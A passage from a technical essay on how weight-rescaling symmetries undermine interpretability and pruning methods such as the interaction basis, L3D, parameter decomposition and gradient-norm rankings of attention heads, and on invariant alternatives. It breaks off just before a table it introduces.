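The 2024 paper uses a "behavioral loss" to decide which changes to the weights count as free. This loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original on the training data. The original weights always minimize it, even if training stopped early, so the gradient there is zero and the extra term that breaks congruence away from a minimum does not arise.

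As in K-FAC, the derivative of an output with respect to a weight is an activation times a gradient passed back from later layers. Each of these factors is a source of free directions.

The activations of a layer may be linearly dependent. Suppose the activation of unit 3 always equals the sum of the activations of units 1 and 2. Then adding any multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ to the weights from these units into a unit of the next layer doesn't change the network's output. If the next layer has 50 units, this one dependence gives 50 free directions in parameter space.

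The gradients that reach a layer may also be linearly dependent. Moving the layer's output in some direction then has no first-order effect on the later layers, and weight changes that move the output only in that direction have zero curvature. Higher-order terms can still raise the loss, so a zero eigenvalue from this source doesn't guarantee a free direction.

The remaining source is synchronized ReLU units, which switch on and off for the same training examples. Together, these units act as a linear layer, so an invertible matrix with no negative entries can mix them and the next layer can undo the mixing. Three synchronized units with independent incoming weights have nine free directions, while ordinary rescaling gives only three. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

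All three can be broader than weight symmetries because they only need to hold on the training data. Two such networks might give different outputs on an unusual input. For dependent activations, the paper responds that weight decay pushes the free weights towards zero, so a trained network tends to ignore directions that were absent from the training data.

### A basis that does not depend on how the activations are written

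The interaction basis removes the first two kinds of freedom, dependent activations and dependent gradients. For the activations $f(x)$ of one layer and the network's outputs $y_k$, it uses two matrices:

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[ff^\top\big],\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \nabla_f y_k\,\nabla_f y_k^\top\Big].$$

$A$ describes how the activations vary, as in K-FAC, and $M$ describes how strongly the outputs respond to them. The method first rotates and rescales the activations so that $A$ becomes the identity, dropping directions in which they never vary. It then rotates to the eigenvectors of $M$, which leaves $A$ as the identity, and drops directions that have no effect on the outputs. Finally, it sets the length of each axis.

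Now replace $f$ by $Rf$ and the next weight matrix $W$ by $WR^{-1}$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix. The two matrices change in opposite ways:

$$A\to RAR^\top,\qquad M\to R^{-\top}MR^{-1},\qquad AM\to R\,(AM)\,R^{-1}.$$

The eigenvalues of the product $AM$ therefore stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the interaction basis also stays the same for every invertible $R$, apart from the sign of each axis, unless $M$ has repeated eigenvalues after the first step. Repeated eigenvalues determine only an eigenspace, as in the three-unit example.

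This result covers permutation and positive rescaling of ReLU units. Applied to the right activations, it also covers up-down rescaling in a gated MLP and value-output mixing in an attention head. It covers the mixing of synchronized units on the training data too, although the method does not use that freedom to simplify anything. A general $R$ does not commute with ReLU, so in a ReLU layer it is not a weight symmetry and only changes how one writes the activations.

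The two-unit network shows the difference from the Hessian. Rescaling its second unit to $(4,\,0.25)$ raised the top Hessian eigenvalue from 3 to 16.6. The product $AM$ goes from

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.375\\6&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and both matrices have eigenvalues 3 and 0. The method keeps one feature in both networks, and it is the same one, $x_1+x_2$.

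This invariance assumes a fixed dataset, which determines $A$, and a fixed measure of distance between outputs, which enters $M$. Under those conventions, equivalent networks get the same features, so the basis is canonical in the sense needed to answer the objection. But in this example the feature is just the network's output. The 2024 paper shows more generally that, for networks with only linear layers, the axes line up with the principal components of the output. These components summarize the function correctly but reveal little about how separate parts of the network produce it.

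### Better graphs for toy models, not for language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that uses gradients of the next layer's features instead of gradients of the final output. This variant takes less compute and gave similar results. They represented each network as a graph, with features as nodes and the influence of one feature on another as links, and counted how many links they had to keep to preserve performance. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them.

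One test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Transformers usually solve this task with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, so the researchers knew roughly which features to expect. In the middle layer, PCA included about 14 irrelevant features across the five models, while the new basis included three. The new basis always needed fewer links than PCA across the attention layer, but across the MLP layer it needed fewer in only three of the five models. Its features also did not match single frequencies consistently better than PCA's.

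The results were clearer for five small classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. The new basis needed fewer links at every layer, and keeping 25 links between each pair of layers left one model within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy. The basis also separated animals from vehicles along a single direction, while PCA spread the distinction over several. When the researchers set this feature to its average value for the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had interpreted it correctly.

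On language models the method mostly failed. In GPT2-small, the first four directions encoded a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear interpretation. PCA did about as well, and with either basis the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the links before the loss rose by 0.1. In the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the method's links were consistently sparser than PCA's. But the method didn't make the features of either model easier to interpret, and no separate modules appeared.

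Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their mistake was assuming a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a network stores many rarely active features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own axis. A reader commenting on a summary by Apollo Research, the organisation behind both papers, asked whether saturated attention scores had blocked the gradients. The respondent doubted it, because gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline gave similar results, and also blamed the network having more features than dimensions.

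So a basis can be canonical without being interpretable. Removing the dependence on weight symmetries did not solve the harder problem of deciding what kind of object to look for.

### Reconstructing gradients from a few directions

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method that looks for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, and allows more of them than a set of perpendicular axes might capture. The premise is that a network with many free directions on the whole dataset should have even more on any one input, so each input should depend on only a few subnetworks.

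L3D works in four steps:

1. Pick an input, and pick the network's output on another random input as a reference.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the divergence $D$ between the two outputs. The divergence is a normalised squared error for the toy models and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for models that output probabilities.
3. Compute a coefficient for each subnetwork, keep the largest 10% of the coefficients across a batch, and rebuild the gradient from those:

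$$\nabla_W D\approx\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}u_i\,\big(v_i^\top\nabla_W D\big).$$

4. Adjust the vectors $v_i$ and $u_i$ to reduce the Euclidean length of the error, divided by the length of the gradient. Reset each $u_i$ to length 1 after every update.

The vectors $u_i$ are the subnetworks. Each has the same shape as the weights it covers, but the method limits its rank to save memory. To test one, the researchers add a multiple of it to the weights and see which outputs change.

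Without the limit on how many coefficients to keep, this would be close to an eigenvector method, because the best low-dimensional reconstruction in squared error uses the top eigenvectors of the average outer product of the gradients, a matrix built much like the Fisher matrix. The limit allows the subnetworks to overlap and specialise.

The toy models had known parts to recover:

| Task | Subnetworks recovered | Reconstruction error |
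|---|---|---|
| Copy 5 sparse inputs through 2 hidden units | One per input | 19% |
| Compute mixtures of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | One per input | 6.4% |
| Compute the squares of 5 inputs in a deeper network | One per input | 32% |

In the second task, the researchers could estimate the true mixing coefficients from the subnetworks, with a squared correlation of 0.92. They attribute much of the high error in the third task to the 10% setting, which allowed each example less than one subnetwork on average. In a fourth task, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five. The method found one subnetwork for each of the six groups and left two others unused.

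The evidence from real models is more preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues split an attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. One was most relevant to texts ending in "Once upon", and another to texts ending in "Thank", where the next word is "you". Most seemed interpretable to the researchers, but the reconstruction error was 40%. For a block of MobileNetV3-small, a convolutional image classifier, the error was 23%. Some of its subnetworks responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, but many were less clear. Another 40% were never active.

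### Gradients change one way and steps the other

What happens to this objective under a weight symmetry? The answer follows from the method's equations, not from an experiment in the paper. By the rule behind congruence, a linear symmetry $T$ turns a step $s$ in the weights into $Ts$ and a gradient $g$ into $T^{-\top}g$, so their inner product survives:

$$(T^{-\top}g)^\top(Ts)=g^\top T^{-1}T s=g^\top s .$$

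A coefficient $v_i^\top\nabla_W D$ is the inner product of a direction $v_i$ and a gradient, so reparameterizing the weights doesn't change it if $v_i$ transforms the way a small step in the weights does. The rank of a subnetwork also stays the same under the common symmetries, because they multiply each weight matrix on the left or right by an invertible matrix.

Reparameterization changes the reconstruction error, because the error measures a difference between gradients and $T^{-\top}$ changes the length of that difference. Suppose half the examples for the two-unit network give the gradient $(2,2,0,0)$, with length 2.83, and the other half give $(0,0,1,1)$, with length 1.41, where the weights are in the order $a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2$. If only one subnetwork is allowed, using it for the first unit gives the smallest error. Rescaling the second unit's weights to $(4,\,0.25)$ turns its gradient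 into $(0,0,0.25,4)$, with length 4.01, and the best single subnetwork is now the second unit. Requiring each $u_i$ to have length 1 also affects which coefficients are largest, so the choice of active subnetworks depends on scale too.

A further difficulty is that L3D uses the $u_i$ in two ways. In the reconstruction, they add up to a gradient, so under a symmetry they should change like gradients. In the intervention, they are steps in the weights, so they should change like weight steps. In the one-unit network at $(1,1)$, the gradient and the step that L3D would take are parallel, but after rescaling the weights to $(10,\,0.1)$ they point in different directions, just as the old and new top eigenvectors did. The two uses agree in every copy of the network only if the symmetry preserves lengths and angles.

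Chrisman and colleagues use unit length for a practical reason, to keep the $u_i$ and $v_i$ similar in size. They say that degeneracy helps the method because it makes small-step approximations reliable over larger distances, but that argument does not determine which length to use.

Still, subnetworks have an advantage over eigenvectors, because they can transform along with the gradients under a symmetry. Suppose that half the gradients are $(1,0)$ and the other half are $(1,1)$. The sum of their outer products has a top eigenvector of about $(0.85,\,0.53)$, which lies between the two gradient directions. If a symmetry multiplies the second coordinate of each gradient by 4, the gradients become $(1,0)$ and $(1,4)$, and the top eigenvector moves to about $(0.26,\,0.97)$, almost along the second direction. A sparse method with two subnetworks can fit both directions perfectly before and after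 the change, and the symmetry maps the first pair of subnetworks to the second.

A perfect fit has zero error in every norm. When the fit is imperfect, the choice of norm determines which errors the method tolerates. L3D's reported errors range from 6.4% to 40%, so its norm matters most for the real models. L3D's second toy task would make a good test because its hidden layer is linear, so any invertible $5\times5$ matrix can mix the hidden units without changing the function. A researcher could apply such a matrix, run L3D again and check whether it still recovers the known coefficients.

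### Components that add up to the weights

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, splits the weights instead of the gradients. It learns components $P_1,P_2,\dots$, each able to span every layer, and trains them with three losses. Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between $\sum_cP_c$ and the original weights. Minimality requires that a few components suffice for any one input. To compute it, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with the sum of only the top few, and compares the result with the original network's output. Simplicity penalises the singular values of each active component's matrices, raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 1, as a stand-in for rank.

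The paper's method recovers known mechanisms in toy models. In one model, a network with 50 neurons approximates 100 functions, and the method finds a component for each function. In another, the neurons are in two layers, and single components span both, though more components mix two functions than in the first model. The method needs too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings for use on large models.

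Under a linear symmetry $T$, each component $P_c$ should become $TP_c$. A component's estimated contribution is an inner product between $P_c$ and the gradients of the outputs, so it does not change, and the same components stay in the top few. The ablated network has weights $T\sum P_c$ instead of $\sum P_c$, but its output is the same because $T$ preserves the function at every weight setting, including untrained ones. Minimality is therefore invariant, which is an improvement on L3D. An optional extra term that matches hidden activations is not invariant, since rescaling a unit changes the size of its activations.

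The symmetry preserves faithfulness only if the components add up exactly to the original weights, in which case their transformed versions add up to the transformed weights. Otherwise, the symmetry changes how much each error counts. For example, if an incoming weight is off by 0.1 and the symmetry multiplies it by 4, the squared error grows from 0.01 to 0.16.

The simplicity penalty depends on scale even when everything else is exact. An attention head with two value dimensions, whose value and output matrices are both the identity, can be split into two components along the axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or along the diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both splits add up to the same weights. All the nonzero singular values are 1, so both splits have a penalty of 4 when both components are active.

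If we stretch the first value dimension by 4 and shrink the matching part of the output matrix by 4, the penalty with $p=0.5$ is 4.5 for the axis split and about 5.12 for the diagonal one. Stretching along $(1,1)$ instead swaps the two penalties. If the two splits are equally minimal on the data, an arbitrary choice among equivalent heads determines which components the method prefers. Rank itself would not have this problem, since each component has rank one in every equivalent head.

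These conclusions follow from the losses. The authors raise a related problem. They would like the method to be "entirely indifferent" to changes that leave the underlying algorithm alone, but acknowledge that changes that mix layers do affect it. A computation spread over two layers can have a higher total rank than the same computation in one, and the penalty then favours the one-layer version. Their worry is about rank itself, which depends on where the layers are, whereas the head example shows a problem with the stand-in for rank that arises without mixing layers.

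One of their successful tests used a toy model that could not have exposed the dependence on scale, because it encodes and decodes with the same matrix, computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. Mixing its hidden units preserves the function only if the mixing is a rotation or reflection, which leaves every term of the objective unchanged. The model with 50 ReLU neurons has separate incoming and outgoing weights, so a rescaled copy of it would be a fairer test.

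### Random and adversarial ablation

Two successors also aim for components that add up to the weights, but they test differently whether an input needs a component. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) scales down the supposedly unneeded components by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. Its components are rank-one matrices, so it needs no penalty on singular values. Adversarial parameter decomposition (2026) instead searches for the ablation that does the most damage.

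The same algebra applies to both. Multiplying a component by a number between 0 and 1 commutes with $T$, so every random ablation has a counterpart in an equivalent network that gives the same output. The most damaging ablation also does the same damage in both networks if the adversary can choose from the same multipliers in each. A penalty on how many components an input needs depends only on those multipliers, so it doesn't change either, but a squared error between weights still depends on their scale.

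| Term | Effect of a symmetry that stretches the weights |
|---|---|
| Attribution, or any product of a gradient and a weight step | None |
| Rank of a component | None |
| Output after top-k, random or adversarial ablation | None |
| Components add up exactly to the weights | Remains true |
| Squared error when they do not | Changes |
| Penalty on singular values | Changes |
| L3D's reconstruction error and unit lengths | Change |

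Sparsity therefore answers part of the objection. Whether a component is needed for an input depends on the network's outputs, so the result is the same for equivalent networks if their components correspond. Sparsity could also isolate one mechanism where an eigenvector would blend several. But training must first find the components, by balancing sparsity against errors and penalties that mostly use the default metric on the weights. Keeping the faithfulness error small limits the metric's influence, and using rank-one components removes another part of it.

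L3D remains the most vulnerable of these methods to the reparameterization objection, because its only loss is Euclidean and its errors on real models are large. Balancing the weights first would help, as it would for the OLMo-2 edit, but the result would again depend on the chosen convention.

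## Ranking attention heads after rewriting the same model

Attention heads are a simpler case than learned subnetworks because the architecture defines them in advance. Researchers only have to decide which heads matter most, so they can test the ranking claim separately from the grouping claim. Kim does this with trained language and vision models by rescaling each head's weights without changing the model's output, then checking whether the ranking stays the same.

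### Rescaling, checking and ranking

The score being tested is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a head's weights. A large norm supposedly means the head is important, so to shrink a model, people prune (remove) the heads with the smallest norms.

The audit multiplies a head's query weights by a positive number $c$ and divides its key weights by $c$. This is the simplest case of query-key mixing, so the output stays the same, but the gradients change by the inverse factors:

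$$W_Q\to cW_Q,\quad W_K\to \tfrac1c W_K,\qquad \nabla_{W_Q}L\to\tfrac1c\nabla_{W_Q}L,\quad \nabla_{W_K}L\to c\,\nabla_{W_K}L .$$

Each head in a layer gets its own $c$. In the main audits, which use models with 12 heads per layer, $c$ ranges from 0.125 to 10. Other audits rescale the value and output weights in the same way.

Kim first runs both copies on the same examples and compares their outputs. If the predictions differ by more than rounding error can explain, the audit is invalid. Rewriting the classifiers did not change any of their predictions. Kim then computes the gradients of both copies and compares the two rankings.

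The audit bears on curvature because each diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix is the average square of one gradient component:

$$F_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_{\theta_i}\log p_\theta(y\mid x))^2\big].$$

People often score importance using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. If rescaling divides a weight's gradient by $c$, it divides the weight's diagonal entry by $c^2$. For example, a rescaling that multiplies a weight by 10 makes its gradient 10 times smaller and its Fisher entry 100 times smaller.

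An established method for pruning heads avoids this weakness. Kim notes that it takes the derivative with respect to a mask, a multiplier on each head's output. Rescaling weights inside the head doesn't change that derivative, so the audit is evidence against raw gradient norms but not against every method that uses gradients.

### Any order of heads is possible

Kim proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order. For one head, let $q$ and $k$ be the squared gradient norms of its query and key weights, both positive. After rescaling by $c$, the head's squared score is

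$$S(c)^2=\frac{q}{c^2}+k\,c^2 .$$

This is never less than $2\sqrt{qk}$, and it grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero or infinity. Since it varies continuously, it takes every value above the minimum. We can therefore put the heads in any order by choosing target scores that are above every head's minimum and increase in that order, then setting each head's $c$ to reach its target. Changing one head's $c$ does not affect the others.

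For example, suppose one head has $q=9$ and $k=1$, and another has $q=k=1$. Their squared scores are 10 and 2. Rescaling the second head by $c=4$ raises its squared score to about 16.06, so it now ranks first.

Kim applied this construction to a layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads. The factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53, and no output changed by more than 0.000008.

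The proof uses only the form of $S(c)^2$, so it also applies to the diagonal Fisher. If $F_Q$ and $F_K$ are the sums of a head's diagonal entries for its query and key weights, rescaling changes their total to $F_Q/c^2+c^2F_K$. Rescaling can therefore also produce any ranking of the heads by total Fisher curvature.

The theorem requires heads that can be rescaled independently. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and must use the same $c$, so the theorem applies to rankings of groups.

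### What happened in trained models

The main results come from 66 audits of single layers in classifiers trained on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Kim compared the three highest-scoring heads before and after rescaling. The median overlap was 1/3, so two of the three heads changed in a typical audit, and all three changed in some.

To see whether this affects pruning, Kim ranked all 144 heads of a model together and removed the lowest 22. The largest effect was in ELECTRA, a language model fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative:

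| ELECTRA on sentiment classification | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 95.18% |
| Pruned using gradients at the original weights | 50.92% |
| Pruned using gradients at the rescaled weights | 94.84% |

With two classes, an accuracy of 50.92% is close to guessing. The two sets of removed heads had 18 heads in common. The set chosen from the original weights included every head in the final layer, while the other included all but two of them.

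This result shows that the decision is arbitrary. It does not show that rescaling spoils a good ranking, because here the weights that training produced gave the bad mask. It also shows that the size of the disagreement is a poor predictor of the damage. The two masks had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both masks divided by the number in either) of 0.692. No pair in the 14 audits of this kind had a higher index, and the median was 0.517.

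Kim found the same instability in other kinds of model. In a vision transformer, accuracy after removing the 22 heads ranked most important was 15.75% with one copy's ranking and 89.62% with the other's. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, the median overlap of the top three heads was again 1/3. In TinyLlama, a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, Kim rescaled the up and down weights of the gated MLPs, the symmetry that affects the OLMo-2 edit. The median overlap between the two copies' top 128 neurons out of 5,632 was 0.352.

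### Scores that rescaling does not change

Kim tests three main remedies. Balancing rescales each head to a standard copy before computing gradients. For the value and output weights, the factor is

$$c=\sqrt{\|W_O\|/\|W_V\|},\qquad W_V\to cW_V,\quad W_O\to W_O/c,$$

which gives both matrices the same norm. Every rescaled copy of the head leads to the same balanced copy.

Another remedy multiplies the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient. With $p$ running over a head's weight matrices, the score is

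$$I^{\text{path}}=\Big(\sum_p\|\theta_p\|^2\,\|\nabla_{\theta_p}L\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Rescaling multiplies one norm in each product by $c$ and divides the other by $c$.

Function-space ablation avoids gradients. It removes head $j$ and measures how far the model's outputs $z$ move on average:

$$I_j^{\text{func}}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\|z_\theta(x)-z_{\theta\setminus j}(x)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This takes an extra run of the model for each head, but it measures the effect of the removal directly. With each of these three remedies, both copies had the same top three heads in all 66 audits.

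In one layer of the language model RoBERTa, Kim also tried dividing each squared gradient component by its diagonal Fisher entry. These entries use the true labels instead of labels drawn from the model, but they scale in the same way. The division raised the overlap of the top three heads from 1/3 to 1. The scaling cancels only approximately, because the method adds a small constant to each Fisher entry to avoid dividing by very small numbers, and that constant does not scale with the weights.

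Multiplying a whole matrix by one number is the simplest symmetry of a head. Value-output mixing allows any invertible matrix between the two factors, and some of the remedies fail under it. Take a head whose value and output matrices are both the $2\times2$ identity, and suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to their product is also the identity. A stretched copy has

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

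The product is still the identity, so the head computes the same function. The two matrices also have equal norms, so balancing does not change them.

| Score | Original head | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2 | 5.67 |
| Gradient norm after balancing | 2 | 5.67 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 2.83 | 22.7 |
| Output change when the head is removed | Same | Same |
| Quotient score | 1.41 | 1.41 |

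### The quotient score

The last row of the table uses a score that Kim designed for pairs of factors. Write $V$ and $O$ for the value and output matrices, with $r$ columns and $r$ rows respectively, and $D_V$ and $D_O$ for their gradients. With $P=V^\top V$, $Q=OO^\top$ and $\Psi=D_OO^\top$, the score is given by

$$I_{\text{quot}}^2=\operatorname{tr}(P^{-1}D_OD_O^\top)+\operatorname{tr}(Q^{-1}D_V^\top D_V)-\operatorname{tr}(Q^{-1}\Psi^\top P^{-1}\Psi).$$

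The first term measures the part of the loss gradient with respect to $VO$ that lies along changes to this product made by varying $O$, and the second measures the part along changes made by varying $V$. The third subtracts the overlap between them. The result is the length of the gradient restricted to changes that keep the product's rank at $r$. Every equivalent copy has the same product and therefore the same score.

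In the network with two weights $a$ and $b$, each of the three terms equals $(ab-1)^2$, so the score is $|ab-1|$. This is the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to $ab$, and it is the same at every point of the orbit.

Kim proves that the score is invariant under every invertible mixing when both factors have full rank $r$. The support for the score is mathematical, since the reported audits test only the other remedies. Computing the score requires only the gradients of the factors and the inverses of two small matrices.

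The price is that the score covers the pair as a whole. It can rank heads by their value-output product but cannot rank the dimensions inside a head. Kim argues that those dimensions are not well-defined parts in the first place. The clearest case is a low-rank adapter, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix. Each column of the first matrix, together with the matching row of the second, contributes one piece of the product. Suppose the product is the $2\times2$ identity. Two equally valid ways to divide it are

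$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the first piece changes the product by a matrix of norm 1 in one case and about 10.05 in the other. Kim proves that mixing can make the effect of such a deletion arbitrarily large, and that the smallest possible effect is the product's smallest nonzero singular value. Any curvature score for a single piece therefore measures something that depends on the chosen factors.

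### Invariant rankings can still be poor

Kim warns that invariance "does not guarantee useful component selection". For example, a score that gave every head the value 1 would be invariant but useless. One of the pruning experiments also illustrates this. It removed 28 of RoBERTa's 144 heads in four rounds on a paraphrase recognition task, recomputing the gradients each time. Without balancing, accuracy ended at 89.22% with the original weights and 89.95% with the rescaled weights. With balancing, both copies lost the same heads and ended at 88.24%, slightly below either unbalanced run.

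The audit can therefore rule out a score but cannot show that one is right. Two invariant scores can also rank the same heads differently, and choosing between them requires other evidence, such as the effect of removing heads from the model.

### Does training already balance the weights?

A defender of raw scores can answer that training does not pick a random point on the orbit. It usually includes weight decay, which favours small weights, and on each orbit the smallest weights are the balanced ones. For two weights with $ab=1$,

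$$a^2+b^2=(a-b)^2+2ab=(a-b)^2+2 .$$

The sum is smallest when $a=b$, or when $a=-b$ if the product is $-1$. In general, the two weights are equal in size at the minimum. For a head, the total $c^2\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2/c^2$ is smallest when the two rescaled norms are equal, which is what balancing achieves. Pal and Rai likewise identify the balanced copy of a ReLU network as the one with the smallest norm.

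Even without weight decay, training tends to preserve the balance between the norms of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the inner product of $W_Q$ with its gradient equals the inner product of $W_K$ with its gradient. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two squared norms therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If a head starts with small weights of similar size, its norms cannot drift far apart. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2)$ makes the difference shrink as $e^{-2\beta t}$, where $t$ is training time. These results hold only roughly for common optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately.

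Public models seem to be nearly balanced. Kim measured eight trained checkpoints, and the factors needed to balance their heads were all between 0.837 and 1.077. The largest ratio between paired norms was 1.187 for queries and keys, and 1.429 for values and outputs.

Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs and found that the median and maximum ratios stayed the same to three decimal places. Fine-tuning preserved a balance that was already there, so this result doesn't show that weight decay creates balance. Weight decay in that run shrank the weights by at most two parts in ten million per step, far too little to have much effect.

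Pal and Rai's results on whether training leaves weights balanced are mixed. For the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, they computed the marginal likelihood, a score for how well a model and its assumed uncertainty explain the training data. Its logarithm was about $-10{,}011$ at the trained weights and $-10{,}032$ at the balanced copy, but averaged $-27{,}060$ over random rescalings, so the trained weights were close to balanced for this purpose. A plainer convolutional network was right 77% of the time, but its average confidence under the K-FAC uncertainty estimate was only 53%. Balancing the weights first raised that to 64%. Since balancing leaves the network's function unchanged, training must have left these weights some way from the balanced point.

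Pal and Rai call it "a fragile strategy" to rely on normalisation layers or a particular amount of weight decay to balance a network. A change of optimizer or architecture could remove the balance without visibly affecting accuracy.

Equal norms also do not guarantee that a head's gradient norm is unchanged. The stretched head in the earlier example passes Kim's checkpoint test perfectly, although its gradient norm is almost three times the original's. The figures for public models therefore support the reply for rescaling whole heads, but they do not show how evenly the weights are spread over the dimensions within a head.

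### Milder rescalings and quantization

Factors between 0.125 and 10 are far outside the range in trained models, so Kim repeated the pruning tests with factors between 0.5 and 2. On the paraphrase task, the resulting masks for RoBERTa had a Jaccard index of 0.630, and accuracy after pruning differed by 17.89 percentage points. On a question-answering task, removing the heads ranked most important led to a difference of 18.47 points. On sentiment classification the masks changed too, but accuracy differed by less than one point.

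These tests do not quite establish Kim's conclusion that variation of the size found in ordinary checkpoints is enough to change a decision. A factor of 2 changes the ratio of a head's norms by a factor of 4, while the largest imbalance in the public models was 1.429. The four-round RoBERTa experiment offers a closer comparison, in which the trained weights ended at 89.22% accuracy and their balanced copy at 88.24%. Both copies compute the same function, so the accuracies can differ only if the procedure removed different heads. The natural imbalance therefore did change the decision, but the accuracies differ by only four of the 408 test examples.

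Larger imbalances can arise after training. Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory, and some quantization tools first rescale adjacent layers so that their weights cover similar ranges. Others shrink the activations and enlarge the weights to compensate, because a few very large activations are hard to store precisely. Another compression method rotates the internal representation before deleting rows and columns. The rescaling and rotation preserve the model's function until weights are quantized or deleted, and the person who later ranks the heads may not know about them.

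Kim advises testing a score at several strengths of rescaling. If only the strongest rescalings change the decision, a researcher can still use the score with an explicit convention for the scale of the weights. If factors between 0.5 and 2 change the decision, the researcher should balance the weights first or choose an invariant score.

### Measuring curvature relative to the weights

Gradient norms need only one correction for each matrix, but a curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. One approach is to measure steps in proportion to the weights themselves. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, developed such a measure to answer the 2017 argument about flat minima. They write a network as $f(x)=g(\mathbf{w}\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the features that enter one layer and $\mathbf{w}$ is that layer's weight matrix. For any square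 matrix $R$,

$$\mathbf{w}\big(\phi(x)+R\phi(x)\big)=(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{w}R)\,\phi(x).$$

A proportional change in the features thus has the same effect as a proportional change in the weights. If $R$ is a random rotation times a small number, the second-order change in the loss is, on average, proportional to

$$\sum_{s,s'}\langle \mathbf{w}_s,\mathbf{w}_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

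where $\mathbf{w}_s$ is row $s$ of the matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. If the whole layer doubles in size and its features halve, the inner products grow by a factor of 4 and the traces shrink by the same factor.

Petzka and colleagues claim invariance for single neurons as well as for whole layers. The sum above is invariant for the units that the layer feeds, because scaling unit $s$ affects only row $s$ and its derivatives, but not for the units that feed the layer. In the two-unit network with all weights at 1, the sum for the outgoing weights is $2\times2=4$. Rescaling the second unit's weights to $(4,\,0.25)$ changes the sum to $1.0625\times17\approx18.06$. Normalizing the features first, for example by scaling each to a variance of 1, restores the value of 4.

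"Relative Flatness and Generalization" reports that relative flatness correlates with generalization more strongly than other flatness measures do. Its theory explains the link when small changes in the features do not change the correct label. Relative flatness is less useful for finding mechanisms, because it gives only one number per layer and taking the traces discards the Hessian's eigenvectors.

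Pal and Rai keep the whole matrix. Their method assumes in advance that large weights are unlikely, and the standard version applies this assumption equally to every weight. They apply it at the balanced copy instead and carry it back to the actual weights. If a diagonal matrix $D$ takes the balanced copy to the actual weights, the strength of the preference for small weights becomes

$$\Lambda=\lambda D^{-2},$$

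where $\lambda$ is a single number for the whole network. Under rescaling, $\Lambda$ follows the same congruence rule as the curvature matrix, so the uncertainty in the predictions stays the same. At $(a,b)=(10,\,0.1)$, for example, $\Lambda$ has the diagonal entries $0.01\lambda$ and $100\lambda$. A step in $b$ counts as 100 times as long as an equal step in $a$, which compensates for the greater sensitivity of the output to $b$.

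Pal and Rai use this to estimate uncertainty, but it could also fix a curvature-based ranking. We would solve $Hv=\mu\Lambda v$ instead of the ordinary eigenvector equation, in effect using $\Lambda$ as the metric. Every rescaled copy of the two-unit network would then give the same two groups, and once we convert the result to balanced units, each weight would contribute a quarter of the top group.

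As with the OLMo-2 edit, the answer still depends on the choice of standard copy. With $s$ for the norm of a unit's incoming weights and $t$ for the norm of its outgoing weights, Pal and Rai write their conventions as

$$s^{\,1-\gamma}=t^{\,\gamma},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1,$$

where $\gamma=0.5$ means balanced and $\gamma=0$ fixes the incoming norm at 1. Suppose two units have uncorrelated inputs. The first has weights with a product of 1 and an input variance of 3, and the second has a product of 2 and a variance of 1.4. In the balanced copy, their top curvatures are 6 and 5.6, so the first unit ranks higher. With incoming norms of 1, they are 6 and 7, and the second ranks higher.

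Pal and Rai choose the $\gamma$ with the highest marginal likelihood, which was 0.25 for their clothing classifier and 0.5 in all three runs of the convolutional network. This method gives the same answer for every rescaled copy, but it selects the assumption about weight sizes that best explains the training data, whether or not that assumption yields the groups that best describe the network's mechanisms.

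The two methods cover different symmetries. For relative flatness, the table describes the sum above, before any standardising of the features:

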